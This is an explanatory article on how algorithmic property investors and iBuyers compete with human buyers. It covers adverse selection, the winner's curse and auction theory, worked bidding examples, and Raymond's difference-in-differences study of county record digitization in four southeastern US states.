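# How Competition from Algorithmic Firms Changes Prices and Purchases for Human Buyers, Investors and Sellers

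## What is an algorithmic firm, and whom does it compete with?

An algorithmic firm is a company that bases its buying, lending or pricing decisions on a statistical model trained on data. Such firms trade in houses, shares, loans and retail goods, and in all of these markets they compete with people and companies that rely on human judgment. Economists want to know how this competition affects prices and who ends up owning what. Housing is a good place to start because the two approaches are easy to compare there.

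Amherst is an American property group that buys detached houses and rents them to families. *U.S. Single-Family Rental* (2016), a white paper from its investment arm, Amherst Capital, describes how the group chose houses that year. Software took in about 500 new listings a day from the 21 listing services (shared databases in which estate agents advertise homes) that covered its target areas. It estimated repair costs, rent, taxes and insurance for each house, then computed a capitalization rate, which is a year's rent after running costs divided by the value of the house. Each morning the staff had a "bid list" with projected returns, and an investment professional could change the assumptions before settling on a bid. In the first half of 2016 the models valued close to 130,000 houses. About 18,000 went through a more detailed valuation, inspectors visited some 4,000, and the company bought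 more than 1,500.

*The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2025), a study of housing in four southeastern states, describes how Myers House Buyers, an investor in Georgia, looks for houses in person. Its staff go to open houses, talk to local business owners and think about zoning changes. Many such investors are much smaller, often a contractor or an estate agent with a single rental property. An earlier draft of the paper (Raymond, 2024) lists things these investors know, such as where the traffic is bad, which neighbourhoods have the best parks and how far damp will have weakened a foundation.

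Amherst still relies on human judgment. By 2019 its program was screening around 1,400 listings a day, and Tully (2019), in *Meet the A.I. Landlord That's Building a Single-Family-Home Empire*, found a dozen buying specialists in New York working through the results. The program estimated renovation costs from the company's past jobs on similar houses nearby, and rent from three comparable rented homes within two miles. If the yield was high enough, the team made a cash offer within 12 hours of the listing. But people had chosen the neighbourhoods. One manager spent 150 days a year on the road, and in a suburb of St. Louis he was encouraged by the number of people in Boeing uniforms early in the morning. Amherst is an algorithmic firm because its valuation of a particular house starts from a model's estimate.

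A non-adopter participates in the same market but decides by judgment, without such a model. Non-adopters can still be systematic. Many small investors write a "buy box", a list of criteria such as two or three bedrooms in a certain postcode, and some keep a list of repairs they refuse to take on. These rules are algorithms in a loose sense, but investors base them on experience rather than fitting them to thousands of past sales.

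### Who buys houses

Most buyers are owner-occupiers, households that buy a home to live in. A household may be willing to pay more than a house would fetch on resale because it likes the kitchen or has grandparents nearby. Investors don't have these reasons to pay more, since they buy to rent out or resell. They have to forecast rent, repairs and future price, and a bad forecast costs them money.

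Human investors are companies that buy homes for these purposes and show no sign of using predictive models. Algorithmic investors use such models to choose and value the homes they buy. An institutional investor is a company that owns hundreds or thousands of homes, whether or not it uses models to pick them. Redbrick Partners tried to become one in the early 2000s by having people evaluate the houses. Raymond recounts that it reached 1,000 homes in four years, found it too costly to deal with scattered and dissimilar buildings, and left the business in 2006. This failure helps to explain why large owners of single houses took up models. The effect of the models is hard to isolate, because a big algorithmic landlord differs from a local investor in its access to cheap finance and bulk discounts as well as in its software.

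*Big Capital, Precision Technologies, and Structural Power in the US Housing Market* (Fields, 2023) divides algorithmic investors into two types by what they do with a house after buying it. Companies like Amherst or Invitation Homes keep the house and rent it out. iBuyers, such as Opendoor and Offerpad, use a valuation model to make a quick cash offer, do some repairs and soon resell the house. Zillow, the property-listings company, ran an iBuying business until 2021, and the brokerage Redfin ran one until 2022.

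A landlord that buys a house takes it off the market for other buyers, perhaps for decades, while an iBuyer puts it back within months. The exception is when an iBuyer sells to a landlord, as Zillow did with thousands of its homes when it closed its iBuying business. An iBuyer that pays too much also finds out when it resells the house, whereas a landlord may not know for years.

### What the data leave out

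Recorded information is whatever appears in the data about an asset, such as a house's floor area, number of bedrooms and last sale price. Unrecorded information is what a person can observe but the data lack, such as the tile work in a bathroom or the smell from a nearby farm. It can include costly problems like lead paint in an old house, which an inspection can reveal but property records usually cannot. Records may also be wrong. If the bedrooms were miscounted, a visitor can count them again, but a model uses the number in the file.

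The boundary between what people judge and what software calculates can move. When listing photographs suggested wear and tear, Amherst's buyers helped determine whether the software budgeted for a new roof, so a person's observation became an input to the calculation. The company also sent inspectors, but in the process Tully describes, they came after the seller had accepted the offer. An inspection at that stage can stop a bad purchase, but it can't help the company buy a good house that the model priced too low, because no inspector visits that house.

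Errors caused by missing information often don't average out, which makes them a more serious problem. This happens because of adverse selection, in which a buyer ends up mostly with the assets that better-informed participants did not want at that price. For example, an algorithmic buyer might offer the same sum for two houses with identical records, and only the owner of the one beside a noisy bar might accept.

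Suppose the quiet house is worth $210,000 and the noisy one $190,000. If owners refuse any offer below their house's value, an offer of $200,000, the average value, is accepted only for the noisy house, and the firm loses $10,000 each time. Cutting the offer to $190,000 stops the loss, but then the firm never gets a quiet house. A better model of the same records wouldn't help, because the records for the two houses are identical. The business can survive because some owners of quiet houses will take less for a fast and certain sale. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) bases its account of iBuyers on the tension between the speed that owners value and the accuracy that the buyer gives up to provide it. Tomasz Piskorski, who worked on that study, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that sellers with problematic or overpriced properties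 are more likely to use an iBuyer.

Rival bidders, like sellers, can harm an algorithmic firm by knowing something about a house that the firm doesn't. If a local investor has walked through the noisy house and stopped bidding at $190,000, an algorithmic firm that wins it at $191,000 has won partly because the noise put the investor off.

The winner's curse is a separate problem, in which the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the asset's value. It can occur even when nobody is better informed, and it affects people who bid by judgment as well as companies that use models. A seller who collects offers from several iBuyers and takes the highest will usually sell to the company whose model overestimated the value most. If a house is worth $200,000 and the offers are spread evenly from $190,000 to $210,000, the companies are right on average, but the house still sells for $210,000. Bidders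 can protect themselves by offering less than they think the house is worth, and they need a bigger margin when they have more rivals or their estimates are noisier.

Zillow's exit looks like a case of the winner's curse, though the evidence is only suggestive. Fields writes that the company had to unload properties it "overbought at inflated prices". Zillow itself blamed a shortage of renovation workers and delays in getting materials, while industry observers pointed to its hurry to catch up with other iBuyers. The observers' explanation fits the winner's curse best, because a company that wants volume will accept a smaller safety margin and so buy more houses that it should have passed up.

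### Why beating the expert is a different question

Much of the research on models and experts tests whether a model predicts more accurately than a single decision-maker, such as a judge deciding whether to grant bail or a doctor who suspects a heart attack. These comparisons are difficult because a judge, for example, may care about things the model was never meant to predict, and may notice something at the hearing that isn't in the file. But they are easier in one important way, because a defendant's risk of absconding does not change when another judge starts using better software.

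House prices change when a rival bidder buys better software. Suppose a household will pay up to $200,000 for a house, and its only rival, a local investor, will stop at $180,000. The household gets the house for a little over $180,000. If an algorithmic firm willing to pay up to $192,000 also bids, the household still wins but pays the seller about $12,000 more. A study of the firm's accuracy would miss this transfer because it would compare $192,000 with the true value of the house. A count of the firm's purchases would also miss it because the firm bought nothing.

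So the accuracy of a model's predictions does not by itself determine whether people in the market are better off. Raymond notes that individuals could be worse off even when algorithms improve decisions. In Raymond's hiring example, one firm's model identifies philosophy graduates as overlooked talent for data analysis, other firms follow, and wages rise for every employer who wants to hire them. A model that is no better than people across the whole market might still help sellers in a part of it where people make especially bad mistakes. If models only reproduce human valuations, prices may not change at all. *Human-machine social systems*, a review by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), claims more generally that collective outcomes "cannot be deduced from either human or machine behavior alone".

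Researchers have to compare whole markets, rather than buyers with and without models inside one market, because the buyers without models already pay prices that the others have influenced. Raymond's ideal experiment would allow valuation by model in randomly chosen counties, leave valuation to human judgment in the rest, and compare prices and purchases between the two groups. Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence has to come from events that approximate it.

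### Three routes to people who never deal with the firm

An algorithmic firm can affect such people by bidding against them, making trades that change the prices they learn from, and changing which assets are left for them.

Bidding is the most direct form of competition, and counting only completed purchases understates it. In 2019 sellers accepted only about one in ten of Amherst's offers, and many of the other houses presumably went to buyers who offered more. Buyers who expect an algorithmic rival may also raise their first offer to forestall it, even if the rival never bids. Tsvetkova and colleagues count such reactions to the mere suspicion of a machine's presence among the ways in which systems of humans and machines come to differ from purely human ones. In lending, the equivalent of a higher bid is a lower interest rate, and the borrower gains from it even if the original bank matches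 the rate and keeps the loan.

Algorithmic firms also affect prices indirectly, through comparable sales, the recent prices of similar homes nearby. Buyers, estate agents and appraisers (who value a house for a lender) all rely on these. When an algorithmic firm pays $190,000 for a house, that price enters the next valuation on the street, even if the firm has no interest in the next house. Firms' models use comparable sales too, so one firm's overpayment can raise another firm's estimate. Amherst's valuations in the first half of 2016, for example, drew on about 33 million comparisons with past sales. Researchers can separate this effect from that of competition in bidding, which should raise prices only for houses that the firm could plausibly buy. Comparable sales should also raise the prices of neighbouring houses that it would never bid on.

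If algorithmic buyers concentrate on standard houses with complete records, everyone else chooses from a stock with a larger share of old and unusual ones. This may not matter to a local investor who can judge damp, but it may matter a good deal to a household that wanted a plain three-bedroom house, even if the price of such houses has hardly moved. In credit markets, a lender with a better model of default can win the safe borrowers with lower rates, leaving a bank that relies on judgment to lend to the riskier ones at a rate it had set for the mixture. The adverse selection there falls on the non-adopter, the opposite of the noisy-bar case, because the recorded data distinguished good loans from bad ones and only the rival had made full use of it.

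## Why would algorithmic and human buyers both stay in a market?

In the four states that Raymond studied, algorithmic investors came to account for about a fifth of the houses that investors bought once counties put their records online, and human investors went on buying the rest. Raymond attributes this to people and models making different kinds of mistakes, so that each has the better estimate for some houses. Otherwise, one might expect the algorithmic firms either to take over the market because their estimates were better, or to lose money and leave because they were worse.

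### Two ways to misjudge a house

Let x stand for the recorded information about a house and z for the unrecorded information. Raymond writes the value of the house as

Y = f(x, z) + ε

where f(x, z) is the best prediction anyone could make from complete knowledge of the house, and ε is noise that averages zero and that nobody can foresee. A person who visits the house sees both x and z but may weigh them badly. The person's estimate is

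h(x, z) = f(x, z) + Δ(x, z)

where Δ is human error. For example, buyers may overvalue a swimming pool when the weather is warm. A model has only x to work with, so the best it can do is to estimate the average value of all houses with the same records:

m(x) = E[f(x, z) | x]

Subtracting the person's estimate from the model's gives

m(x) − h(x, z) = (E[f(x, z) | x] − f(x, z)) − Δ(x, z)

Raymond calls the part in brackets the information gap. It is positive for a house with a hidden defect, negative for one with a hidden merit, and zero on average across houses with the same records. Human errors don't have to average out, because people can undervalue a whole class of houses. When a model's estimate is $20,000 above a person's, either the person has made a mistake or the model has missed a defect, and it is impossible to tell which from the size of the difference.

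Raymond infers that the advantage varies from house to house, because both human and algorithmic investors stayed in the market. If Δ were zero for every house, people would always have the better estimate, since they have all the model's information and more, and algorithmic investors would have no reason to enter. If people made mistakes but z had no effect on value, the model would be at least as good on every house, and human investors should disappear.

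This inference is plausible, but both groups could stay in the market for other reasons. A landlord with cheap finance can outbid a local investor without having a better estimate, and a firm that can manage only a limited number of houses will leave some to others, however good its model. Households would stay in any case because they buy homes to live in. The houses each group buys are therefore a better test of the framework than the survival of both groups.

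The formula for m(x) is also idealized because it assumes that the model learns from true values, but many models learn from past sale prices, which people set. If people undervalue every house with a carport by $10,000, a model trained on those sales will undervalue them by $10,000 too. The model avoids a human error only if the error depends on something the model doesn't use, such as the weather on the day of the viewing. A landlord can partly avoid this problem by predicting rent and repair costs instead of price.

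### Bidding for three houses

Raymond's framework doesn't model bidding, so it leaves open how estimates become prices. To see how they might, suppose that three kinds of house are equally common and look identical in the data. House A is worth $200,000. House B is worth $230,000 because of a hidden merit, such as a quiet garden, and house C is worth $170,000 because of a hidden defect, such as damp. People value B and C correctly but undervalue A by $20,000, perhaps because dated wallpaper puts them off. The model's estimate for all three is $200,000.

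In this example, the model's estimates are off by $20,000 on average, and people's by less than $7,000. The model's estimate is $20,000 higher than people's for house A, where people are wrong, and $30,000 higher for house C, where the model is wrong. House C, the damp one, therefore looks like the biggest bargain to the algorithmic firm.

Several people bid for each house. Each sets a limit, and the bidder with the highest limit wins and pays the second-highest. Open bidding works similarly, because the price stops rising when the last rival drops out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), a background paper for that year's economics prize, explains why bidders who know what an object is worth to them should set their limit at that amount. With a lower limit, they could miss the chance to buy it for less than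 it is worth to them, and with a higher one they could overpay. With only people bidding, A sells for $180,000, B for $230,000 and C for $170,000.

An algorithmic firm can't follow the same rule, because it learns something about the house from winning it. If two such firms both bid up to the model's estimate of $200,000, they lose B to people and win A and C, which are worth $185,000 on average. They pay $200,000 for each, so they lose an average of $15,000 per house.

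People make this mistake in experiments too. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses a test by Avery and Kagel in which two bidders each see a number between 1 and 4, and the prize is worth the sum of the two numbers. A bidder who ignores what winning reveals bids their own number plus 2.5, the average of the other number. If both bidders do this, someone holding a 2 wins only when the other number is lower. They then pay that number plus 2.5 for a prize worth that number plus 2, so they lose 0.5. Inexperienced bidders bid this way more often than experienced ones.

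Firms that understand the problem will set their limit at $185,000. If both had a limit of $184,000, either could raise its limit slightly and win every A and C at a small profit, so competition raises the limit until no profit is left. The table shows what happens to prices.

| House | True value | Price with only people bidding | Price with one algorithmic firm | Price with two competing algorithmic firms | Buyer when two firms compete |
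|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $185,000 | Algorithmic firm |
| B | $230,000 | $230,000 | $230,000 | $230,000 | Person |
| C | $170,000 | $170,000 | $170,000 | $185,000 | Algorithmic firm |

The seller of A gains $5,000 from the competition, and the seller of C, the damp house, gains $15,000. The average price of the three houses rises from about $193,000 to $200,000, which is exactly their average value. The algorithmic firms have corrected the average price but made individual prices less accurate, which a researcher who compared only averages would miss. Before the firms arrived, A was $20,000 too cheap and the other two houses were priced correctly. Now A is $15,000 too cheap and C is $15,000 too expensive.

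If people undervalue A by only $12,000, they bid up to $188,000 for it. A firm has to bid more than that to win A, but the A and C houses it would then buy are worth only $185,000 on average, so it would lose money. If it stops at $185,000, it wins only C and loses $15,000 on each house. Competing firms can therefore buy A without a loss only if human error exceeds $15,000, which is the $30,000 defect multiplied by one half, the share of their purchases that have it.

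This threshold depends on how common the defect and the mistake are. If better records exposed half of the damp houses, C would be half as common as A among the remaining lookalikes, and the threshold would fall to $10,000. If people undervalued only half of the A houses, the firms would win fewer good houses for each damp one, and the threshold would rise to $20,000. So a rarer mistake must be bigger for anyone to profit from it. House B makes no difference, because the firms never win it. A better garden would raise the model's estimate for all three houses, but it wouldn't justify a higher bid.

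An algorithmic firm does much better without a rival. If it sets a limit of $200,000, the second-highest limit belongs to a person, so it pays $180,000 for A and $170,000 for C. It makes $20,000 on A and breaks even on C, and prices don't change, because the houses sold for those amounts before. It would make money even if people undervalued A by only $1,000, because their bids would still set the price of C at what it is worth. A second firm that outbid it would have to pay $200,000 for houses worth $185,000 on average. The first firm could therefore keep a rival out by setting a high limit, so the break-even result holds only if both firms compete.

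The outcome also depends on the rules of the sale. A lone firm that must pay its own bid, as with a cash offer, has to offer a little over $180,000 for every house with these records. It then makes about $5,000 per house, C's price rises by $10,000, and the $15,000 threshold applies to this firm too. In open bidding, a firm could learn to tell A from C by watching people drop out at $180,000 for one house and $170,000 for another. Two firms that could do this would not bid on C and would bid A up to its full value.

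### Bidding against someone who knows more

In the example, algorithmic firms have a place in the market because humans make errors. Could a less-informed buyer who makes no errors still do business? *Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber, 1983) studies a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid. One bidder has private information about the object's value, and the others have only public information. The less-informed bidders earn nothing on average.

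In the simplest case, the informed bidder knows the value exactly, and its best bid is the average of all the possible values below the true one. Suppose the public records show only that a house is worth between $170,000 and $230,000, with every value equally likely. An informed buyer who knows it is worth $210,000 will bid $190,000, halfway between $170,000 and $210,000. A less-informed buyer who bids $190,000 therefore outbids the informed buyer only when the house is worth less than $210,000. Houses in that range are worth $190,000 on average, so the less-informed buyer breaks even on average, as they would with any other bid from $170,000 to $200,000.

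The less-informed buyers can't all stay away, because the informed buyer would then offer the lowest price the seller would accept, and one of them could profit by offering slightly more. They can't bid predictably either, because the informed buyer would outbid them by a dollar whenever the house was worth it, and they would win only the bad houses. In equilibrium they vary their bids at random, and the highest of their bids has the same distribution as the informed buyer's bid. *A Correction to Uniqueness in "Competitive Bidding and Proprietary Information"* (Dubra, 2004) corrects a mistake in the original proof that this is the only equilibrium.

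In the example, the informed buyer wins half the houses and makes $10,000 per auction on average. The less-informed buyers win the other half and make nothing. A large market share is therefore weak evidence that a buyer has good estimates.

*An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) tested the theory on American auctions of offshore oil and gas leases between 1959 and 1969. The leases were for tracts next to known deposits, so companies that had drilled on a neighbouring tract ("neighbours") knew more than other bidders ("outsiders"). At least one outsider bid in 69 percent of the auctions, yet outsiders earned about zero profit overall. They lost money on the tracts where no neighbour bid and made money where one did, as one would expect if neighbours stayed away from bad tracts. The neighbours won well over half of the tracts they bid on.

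The neighbours' large profits seem to have depended on a lack of competition with one another. Seventy-four tracts had more than one neighbouring company, but more than one neighbour bid on only 17 of them, and Hendricks and Porter suspect that the neighbours coordinated. Coordination is much harder among local house investors. If several of them know exactly what a house is worth, they will bid the price up to that value, and an algorithmic firm can win only by overpaying.

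This supports Raymond's argument that algorithmic investors need human error. Even in the more favourable case of a single informed rival, they make zero profit on average before paying their data scientists. Better use of public records isn't enough to make a profit when the rival knows everything in those records and more, though algorithmic investors may have another advantage, such as cheap repairs or the speed that lets an iBuyer purchase at a discount.

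The theory also implies that better public records can raise the price an informed buyer pays. Suppose new records show that the house in the example is worth at least $190,000. The buyer who knows that it is worth $210,000 learns nothing from them but will now bid $200,000 instead of $190,000, because less-informed rivals will bid more. Because of this effect, which Hendricks and Porter derive more generally, sellers can gain from digitization even when the buyer is a person who never looks at the records.

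### How the amount of data decides which model wins

In these auctions some bidders know facts that others don't, but buyers with the same data can also disagree because they use different models. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) asks which of them would win an auction. In its theory, the asset is worth more to a buyer who can predict some outcome accurately, as advertising space is worth more to a company that can predict what customers like. The buyers all see the same data but disagree about which variables matter. Since nobody has private information, winning reveals nothing new about the asset, and there is no winner's curse. The highest bidder is the one most confident in its own predictions.

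A buyer's expected squared error has two parts. One is the noise that the buyer believes no model could remove, which the buyer estimates from how badly the model fits the data. The other is uncertainty about the model's coefficients, which grows with the number of variables and shrinks with the number of observations.

Montiel Olea and colleagues give the example of Dr. A, who thinks that one variable matters, and Dr. B, who correctly thinks that 100 do. After five observations, Dr. A is confident because he or she has only one coefficient to estimate, while Dr. B has 100 and is still uncertain. Dr. A therefore wins the auction despite using the wrong model. As data accumulate, Dr. A's predictions remain inaccurate, and the errors look to Dr. A like noise that no model could remove. Dr. B's model fits increasingly well, and Dr. B eventually becomes the more confident of the two.

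They also simulated 63 buyers, each using a model with a different combination of six variables, only five of which mattered. With a single observation, a one-variable model won. As the data grew to 50 observations, larger models took over and the correct model won more and more often, but the model that included the irrelevant sixth variable still won sometimes. They prove that for very large samples, a model that omits a relevant variable never wins, while one that includes irrelevant variables still can. This competition resembles the Akaike criterion, a standard method of choosing between models that penalises extra variables to prevent overfitting, but with about half the penalty.

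This suggests one reason digitization could change who wins. With only a handful of local sales to learn from, an investor with a short list of criteria may be more confident than a company with a hundred variables. With thousands of sales, the company may become the more confident of the two. This switch may not happen if buyers are certain from the start how much noise to expect. They then don't learn from a bad fit, much like an investor who blames every bad purchase on bad luck, and for any model there is some simpler one that beats it, however much data arrives.

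The theory fits competition between algorithmic firms better than competition between a firm and a person, because a person who visits a house has information that isn't in the shared data. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that the winner's curse returns when each buyer has private data.

### Sorting and the erosion of discrimination

In some markets the better predictor does drive out the others. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) models investors who repeatedly bet their wealth on which of several events will happen. An investor's regret is the amount by which the growth of its wealth falls short of that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If its regret grows without limit relative to a rival's, however slowly, its share of total wealth shrinks towards zero. An investor who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and who starts with the correct model among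 a finite number of candidates, drives out learners whose average regret falls to zero. But if every candidate is even slightly wrong, those learners drive out the Bayesian investor.

These investors all bet on the same events, so a small advantage applies to every bet and compounds. But because houses differ, a buyer who is worse at valuing most of them can specialise in the rest.

Raymond compares this specialisation to the economist A. D. Roy's 1951 model, in which people choose the sector where their comparative advantage earns them the most. A comparative advantage is a relative strength, so a buyer can have one without being the best at anything. Suppose a local investor's valuations are off by $8,000 on standard houses and $10,000 on old ones, while a model's are off by $9,000 and $40,000. The investor is more accurate on both, but by much more on old houses, so the investor's comparative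 advantage is in old houses and the model's is in standard ones.

An investor who can afford only a few purchases a year will buy whichever houses bring the highest profit. If the profit is $12,000 on a standard house and $10,000 on an old one, the investor will buy standard houses. Once algorithmic firms bid up the price of standard houses by $5,000, the profit on them falls to $7,000, and the investor switches to old houses despite being no better at judging them than before. If many investors do the same, they will bid up the price of old houses too, so competition from algorithmic firms will raise prices even where those firms hardly buy.

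Raymond also draws on Gary Becker's 1957 argument that competition erodes discrimination. Becker considered employers who dislike hiring members of some group and so offer them less than their work is worth. An employer without this prejudice can hire them cheaply and make a higher profit. As unprejudiced employers expand, they bid up the group's wages, and the discriminating employers lose business because their costs are higher. The same could happen with houses if buyers pay less because of the seller's race. An algorithmic firm could exploit this by valuing houses without taking the seller's race into account, even if it isn't trying to be fair.

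The three-house example suggests that the erosion will often be incomplete. The price of A rises by $5,000 and then stops, still $15,000 below its value, because firms that can't tell A from C have to allow for the risk of damp. If people undervalue A by less than the threshold, competing firms don't correct the price at all. Becker's unprejudiced employer doesn't have this problem as long as it can judge workers as well as its rivals can.

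Competition can bankrupt a company that keeps passing up good workers, but a household that undervalues certain houses just buys a different one, or pays more when a rival bids. So prejudice or error could persist among owner-occupiers indefinitely, even while competition reduces its effect on prices.

### What the theory predicts

Algorithmic firms should enter when usable records become cheap, and they should prefer places with complete records, because fewer defects stay hidden there. Raymond's framework predicts more entry where people make larger mistakes. In the bidding example, small or rare mistakes may not attract several competing firms, though a single firm could still profit from them.

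Algorithmic investors' share should level off well short of the whole market. It should be highest among houses that people undervalue and among houses whose records describe them well. If human investors kept losing share until they had left even the market for old and unusual houses, that would be evidence against the framework.

Raymond contrasts the framework's price predictions with the effect of an ordinary increase in demand, which would raise all house prices alike. If algorithmic firms are exploiting human error, undervalued houses should rise in price relative to similar ones nearby. The timing should also depend on competition, so prices may hardly move with only one algorithmic buyer and start to rise when a second arrives, even if the number of houses they buy stays the same.

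A relative price rise could also mean that the firms are overpaying for houses with hidden defects, as they do for C, so researchers have to check what the firms later earn on the houses they bought. Researchers can separately test which houses human investors buy. Human investors should shift towards houses whose prices are hard to predict from records, even if they don't buy fewer houses in total.

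## How many algorithmic buyers enter, and what draws them?

The theory predicts that algorithmic firms will enter a housing market when usable records become cheap. Comparing counties with and without algorithmic buyers is a poor test because the firms choose where to buy. In Raymond's data, the neighbourhoods where algorithmic investors bought had an average poverty rate of 8%, and 70% of adults had a degree. Where human investors bought, the figures were 15% and 51%. House prices may rise faster in neighbourhoods with less poverty and more graduates, whoever is bidding.

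Suppose prices rise by 8% a year in counties with algorithmic buyers and by 5% elsewhere. The firms may have caused the extra 3 points, or they may have chosen those counties because prices were already rising faster there. If firms instead look for bargains where prices have been falling, the comparison could understate their effect. Adjusting for income and education helps only partly, because a firm may have picked a county for something that isn't in the statistics, such as a factory about to open.

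### When the records went online

Raymond solved this problem by using the fact that county governments moved their property records from paper to online databases. This made models cheaper to use in some counties than in others, for reasons unrelated to house prices.

In each county, a recorder keeps the deeds, which show who bought a house and when, and an assessor keeps a description of each house for tax purposes. When these records were in books and on microfilm, an investor could look up one house at the county office, but training a model on thousands of them would have cost far too much. Digitization let investors easily download past sales and see new ones immediately. In interviews for the 2024 draft of the paper, Raymond heard that seeing new sales immediately mattered most. Private data companies were a poor substitute in the early 2010s because they either lacked the data or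 were slow to update it.

The study covers 400 counties in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee. A movement for open government pushed them all to digitize their records in the 2000s, but they finished in different years. Each needed money, working software, staff to scan thousands of documents and legal permission to keep digital records. Raymond asked county officials when their records first became available online and checked the answers against the Internet Archive's copies of county websites. This took so much work that she limited the study to four states.

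Raymond found that within each state, income, education and vacancy rates hardly predicted which counties digitized early. Population was one of the stronger predictors, but a county one standard deviation larger than average was only 4.5 percentage points more likely to be early. This matters because the dates would be useless if booming counties had digitized first. These comparisons also make it unlikely that investors generally lobbied counties to improve their records before moving in, but they can't rule it out in every case.

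### Measuring the change

The data contain 6.7 million sales of single-family houses between 2009 and 2021. Owner-occupiers bought 89% of the houses, human investors 9% and algorithmic investors 2%. Raymond left out foreclosure sales and sales of several properties at once, so the counts exclude any houses landlords bought in those ways.

She used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that received a treatment with the change in places that had not yet received it. Suppose algorithmic investors bought 0.2% of the houses sold in a county in the year before digitization and 2.2% two years after it. Over the same period, their share in counties that still used paper rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, perhaps because finance had become cheaper everywhere. The estimated effect of digitization is the 2-point rise in the first county minus the 0.2-point rise in the others, or 1.8 points.

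Raymond's equation does this for all the counties and years together:

y(c, t) = α(c) + δ(t) + Σ β(j) · D(c, t, j) + γ · X(c, t) + ε(c, t)

y(c, t) is the share of houses sold in county c in year t that algorithmic investors bought. The constant α(c) absorbs lasting differences between counties, such as distance from a big city, and δ(t) absorbs anything that affected all counties in the same year, such as a change in interest rates. D(c, t, j) equals 1 if year t is j years after county c digitized, and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every value of j except −1, so each β(j) measures how much the share changed between the year before digitization and j years after it. X(c, t) stands for county characteristics such as population, γ for their effects, and ε(c, t) for everything else. The estimates give more weight to counties with more sales.

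β(j) measures the effect of digitization only if, without digitization, the share would have changed by the same amount in digitized and undigitized counties. Buyers must also not respond to digitization before the records go online, and one county's records must not help firms buy in another. All 400 counties eventually digitized, so those that did so after 2017 are the last comparison group.

### Which investors use models?

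Deeds list the buyer but not how the buyer chose the house. Raymond counted companies as investors, excluding organizations such as banks, churches and builders. Large landlords often buy through subsidiaries, so she grouped companies with similar names and nearby mailing addresses. She then searched public filings, news reports, company websites and LinkedIn profiles, and classified a firm as algorithmic if it disclosed that it used a predictive valuation model or an automated acquisition system, or if it had a data science team working on acquisitions.

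Thirty-five firms met this definition, and they bought about 122,000 of the houses. Amherst, Invitation Homes and Progress Residential were among the largest. All other investors counted as human.

This method can mislabel buyers in both directions, because a firm may advertise a model it hardly uses and a small investor may use one without saying so. For the 2024 draft, Raymond looked up by hand only the firms with at least 80 purchases and assumed that almost all smaller ones relied on judgment. An investor who bought five houses a year using valuation software would probably have counted as human. Each firm also keeps one label throughout, though Raymond found none that switched.

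She checked the labels by looking at where firms bought, since people who need to see a house tend to buy close to home. The average human investor made 35% of its purchases in the zip code of its headquarters, compared with 3% for the average algorithmic firm. The shares for the home state were 80% and 21%.

These differences fit the labels, but they would probably exist even if the models were useless. The average algorithmic firm bought 454 houses a year, compared with 1.4 for the average human investor, and a firm that buys hundreds of houses has to spread out its purchases. Redbrick, which owned 1,000 houses and relied on people to evaluate them, might have looked algorithmic on this test. The two groups' responses to digitized records are better evidence that the labels distinguish algorithmic buyers from human ones.

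### How much they bought

Algorithmic investors bought almost nothing in a county before it digitized. Their share of sales then rose to about 1% in the year of digitization and about 2% within three years. The table gives the estimated changes from the year before digitization, with population as the only county characteristic in X. It counts algorithmic investors as "active" in a county if together they bought more than ten houses there that year.

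| Years since digitization | Rise in algorithmic investors' share of sales (percentage points) | Rise in the chance of an active algorithmic investor (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 30 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 47 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 65 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 67 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 68 |

The share peaked after a year and then settled a little lower, even though firms were active in more of the market, possibly because the first entrants quickly bought the best bargains. But only counties that digitized early have five years of data afterward, so the lower share in the last rows may just reflect a different set of counties.

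About 45% of the counties never had an algorithmic investor. Raymond doesn't report how many algorithmic investors competed with one another in the rest. That number matters because in the bidding example a second firm changed prices far more than the first.

Most buyers are households. Raymond calculates that after digitization, human and algorithmic investors together bought 11.7% of houses. Algorithmic investors bought 2.3%, about a fifth of all investor purchases. This is consistent with the prediction that their share would level off well short of the whole market, although limited funds or staff could also have stopped their growth.

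The one-fifth figure is less certain than the 2%. In the 2024 draft, Raymond also found that algorithmic investors bought about 2% of all houses, but put their share of investor purchases at roughly 10%. The average price paid by human investors was about $128,000 in that draft and $223,000 in the latest version, from August 2025, so the group counted as human investors seems to have changed a good deal. These data also count only companies as investors, so a plumber who buys a rental house in his own name is classed as an owner-occupier. If there are many such buyers, the true share is below a fifth.

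Human investors did not buy fewer houses after digitization, according to the raw counts in the 2024 draft. In the newer version, Raymond also estimates the change in their purchases in digitized counties that algorithmic investors entered, adjusting for the firms' choice of county. Human investors there bought about 99 more houses a year, but the standard error is 71, so the estimate is also compatible with no change or a modest fall.

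If human investors bought as many houses as before and total sales didn't change, the algorithmic investors' purchases must have replaced purchases by owner-occupiers, who would have bought about two fewer houses in every hundred. Human investors may also have bought different kinds of houses than before, which the totals wouldn't show.

### Is the jump real?

The estimated average rise is 0.9 percentage points with ordinary regression and between 1.4 and 2.0 with four newer methods.

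The ordinary method's estimate is probably too low because the method sometimes uses already digitized counties for comparison. In the table, the share rises by about 1 point in a county's first digital year and by another 1.5 in its second. Comparing a county in its first year with one in its second therefore makes digitization appear to reduce the share by half a point. Raymond's main estimates use one of the newer methods, which avoid such comparisons.

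The newer methods' plots can also be misleading. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, simulated a treatment that had no effect on places where the outcome was already growing steadily faster than elsewhere. The ordinary method correctly plotted a straight line. One newer method showed a bend at the date of treatment and another showed a sudden drop, because their standard software measured the years before and after treatment against different baselines.

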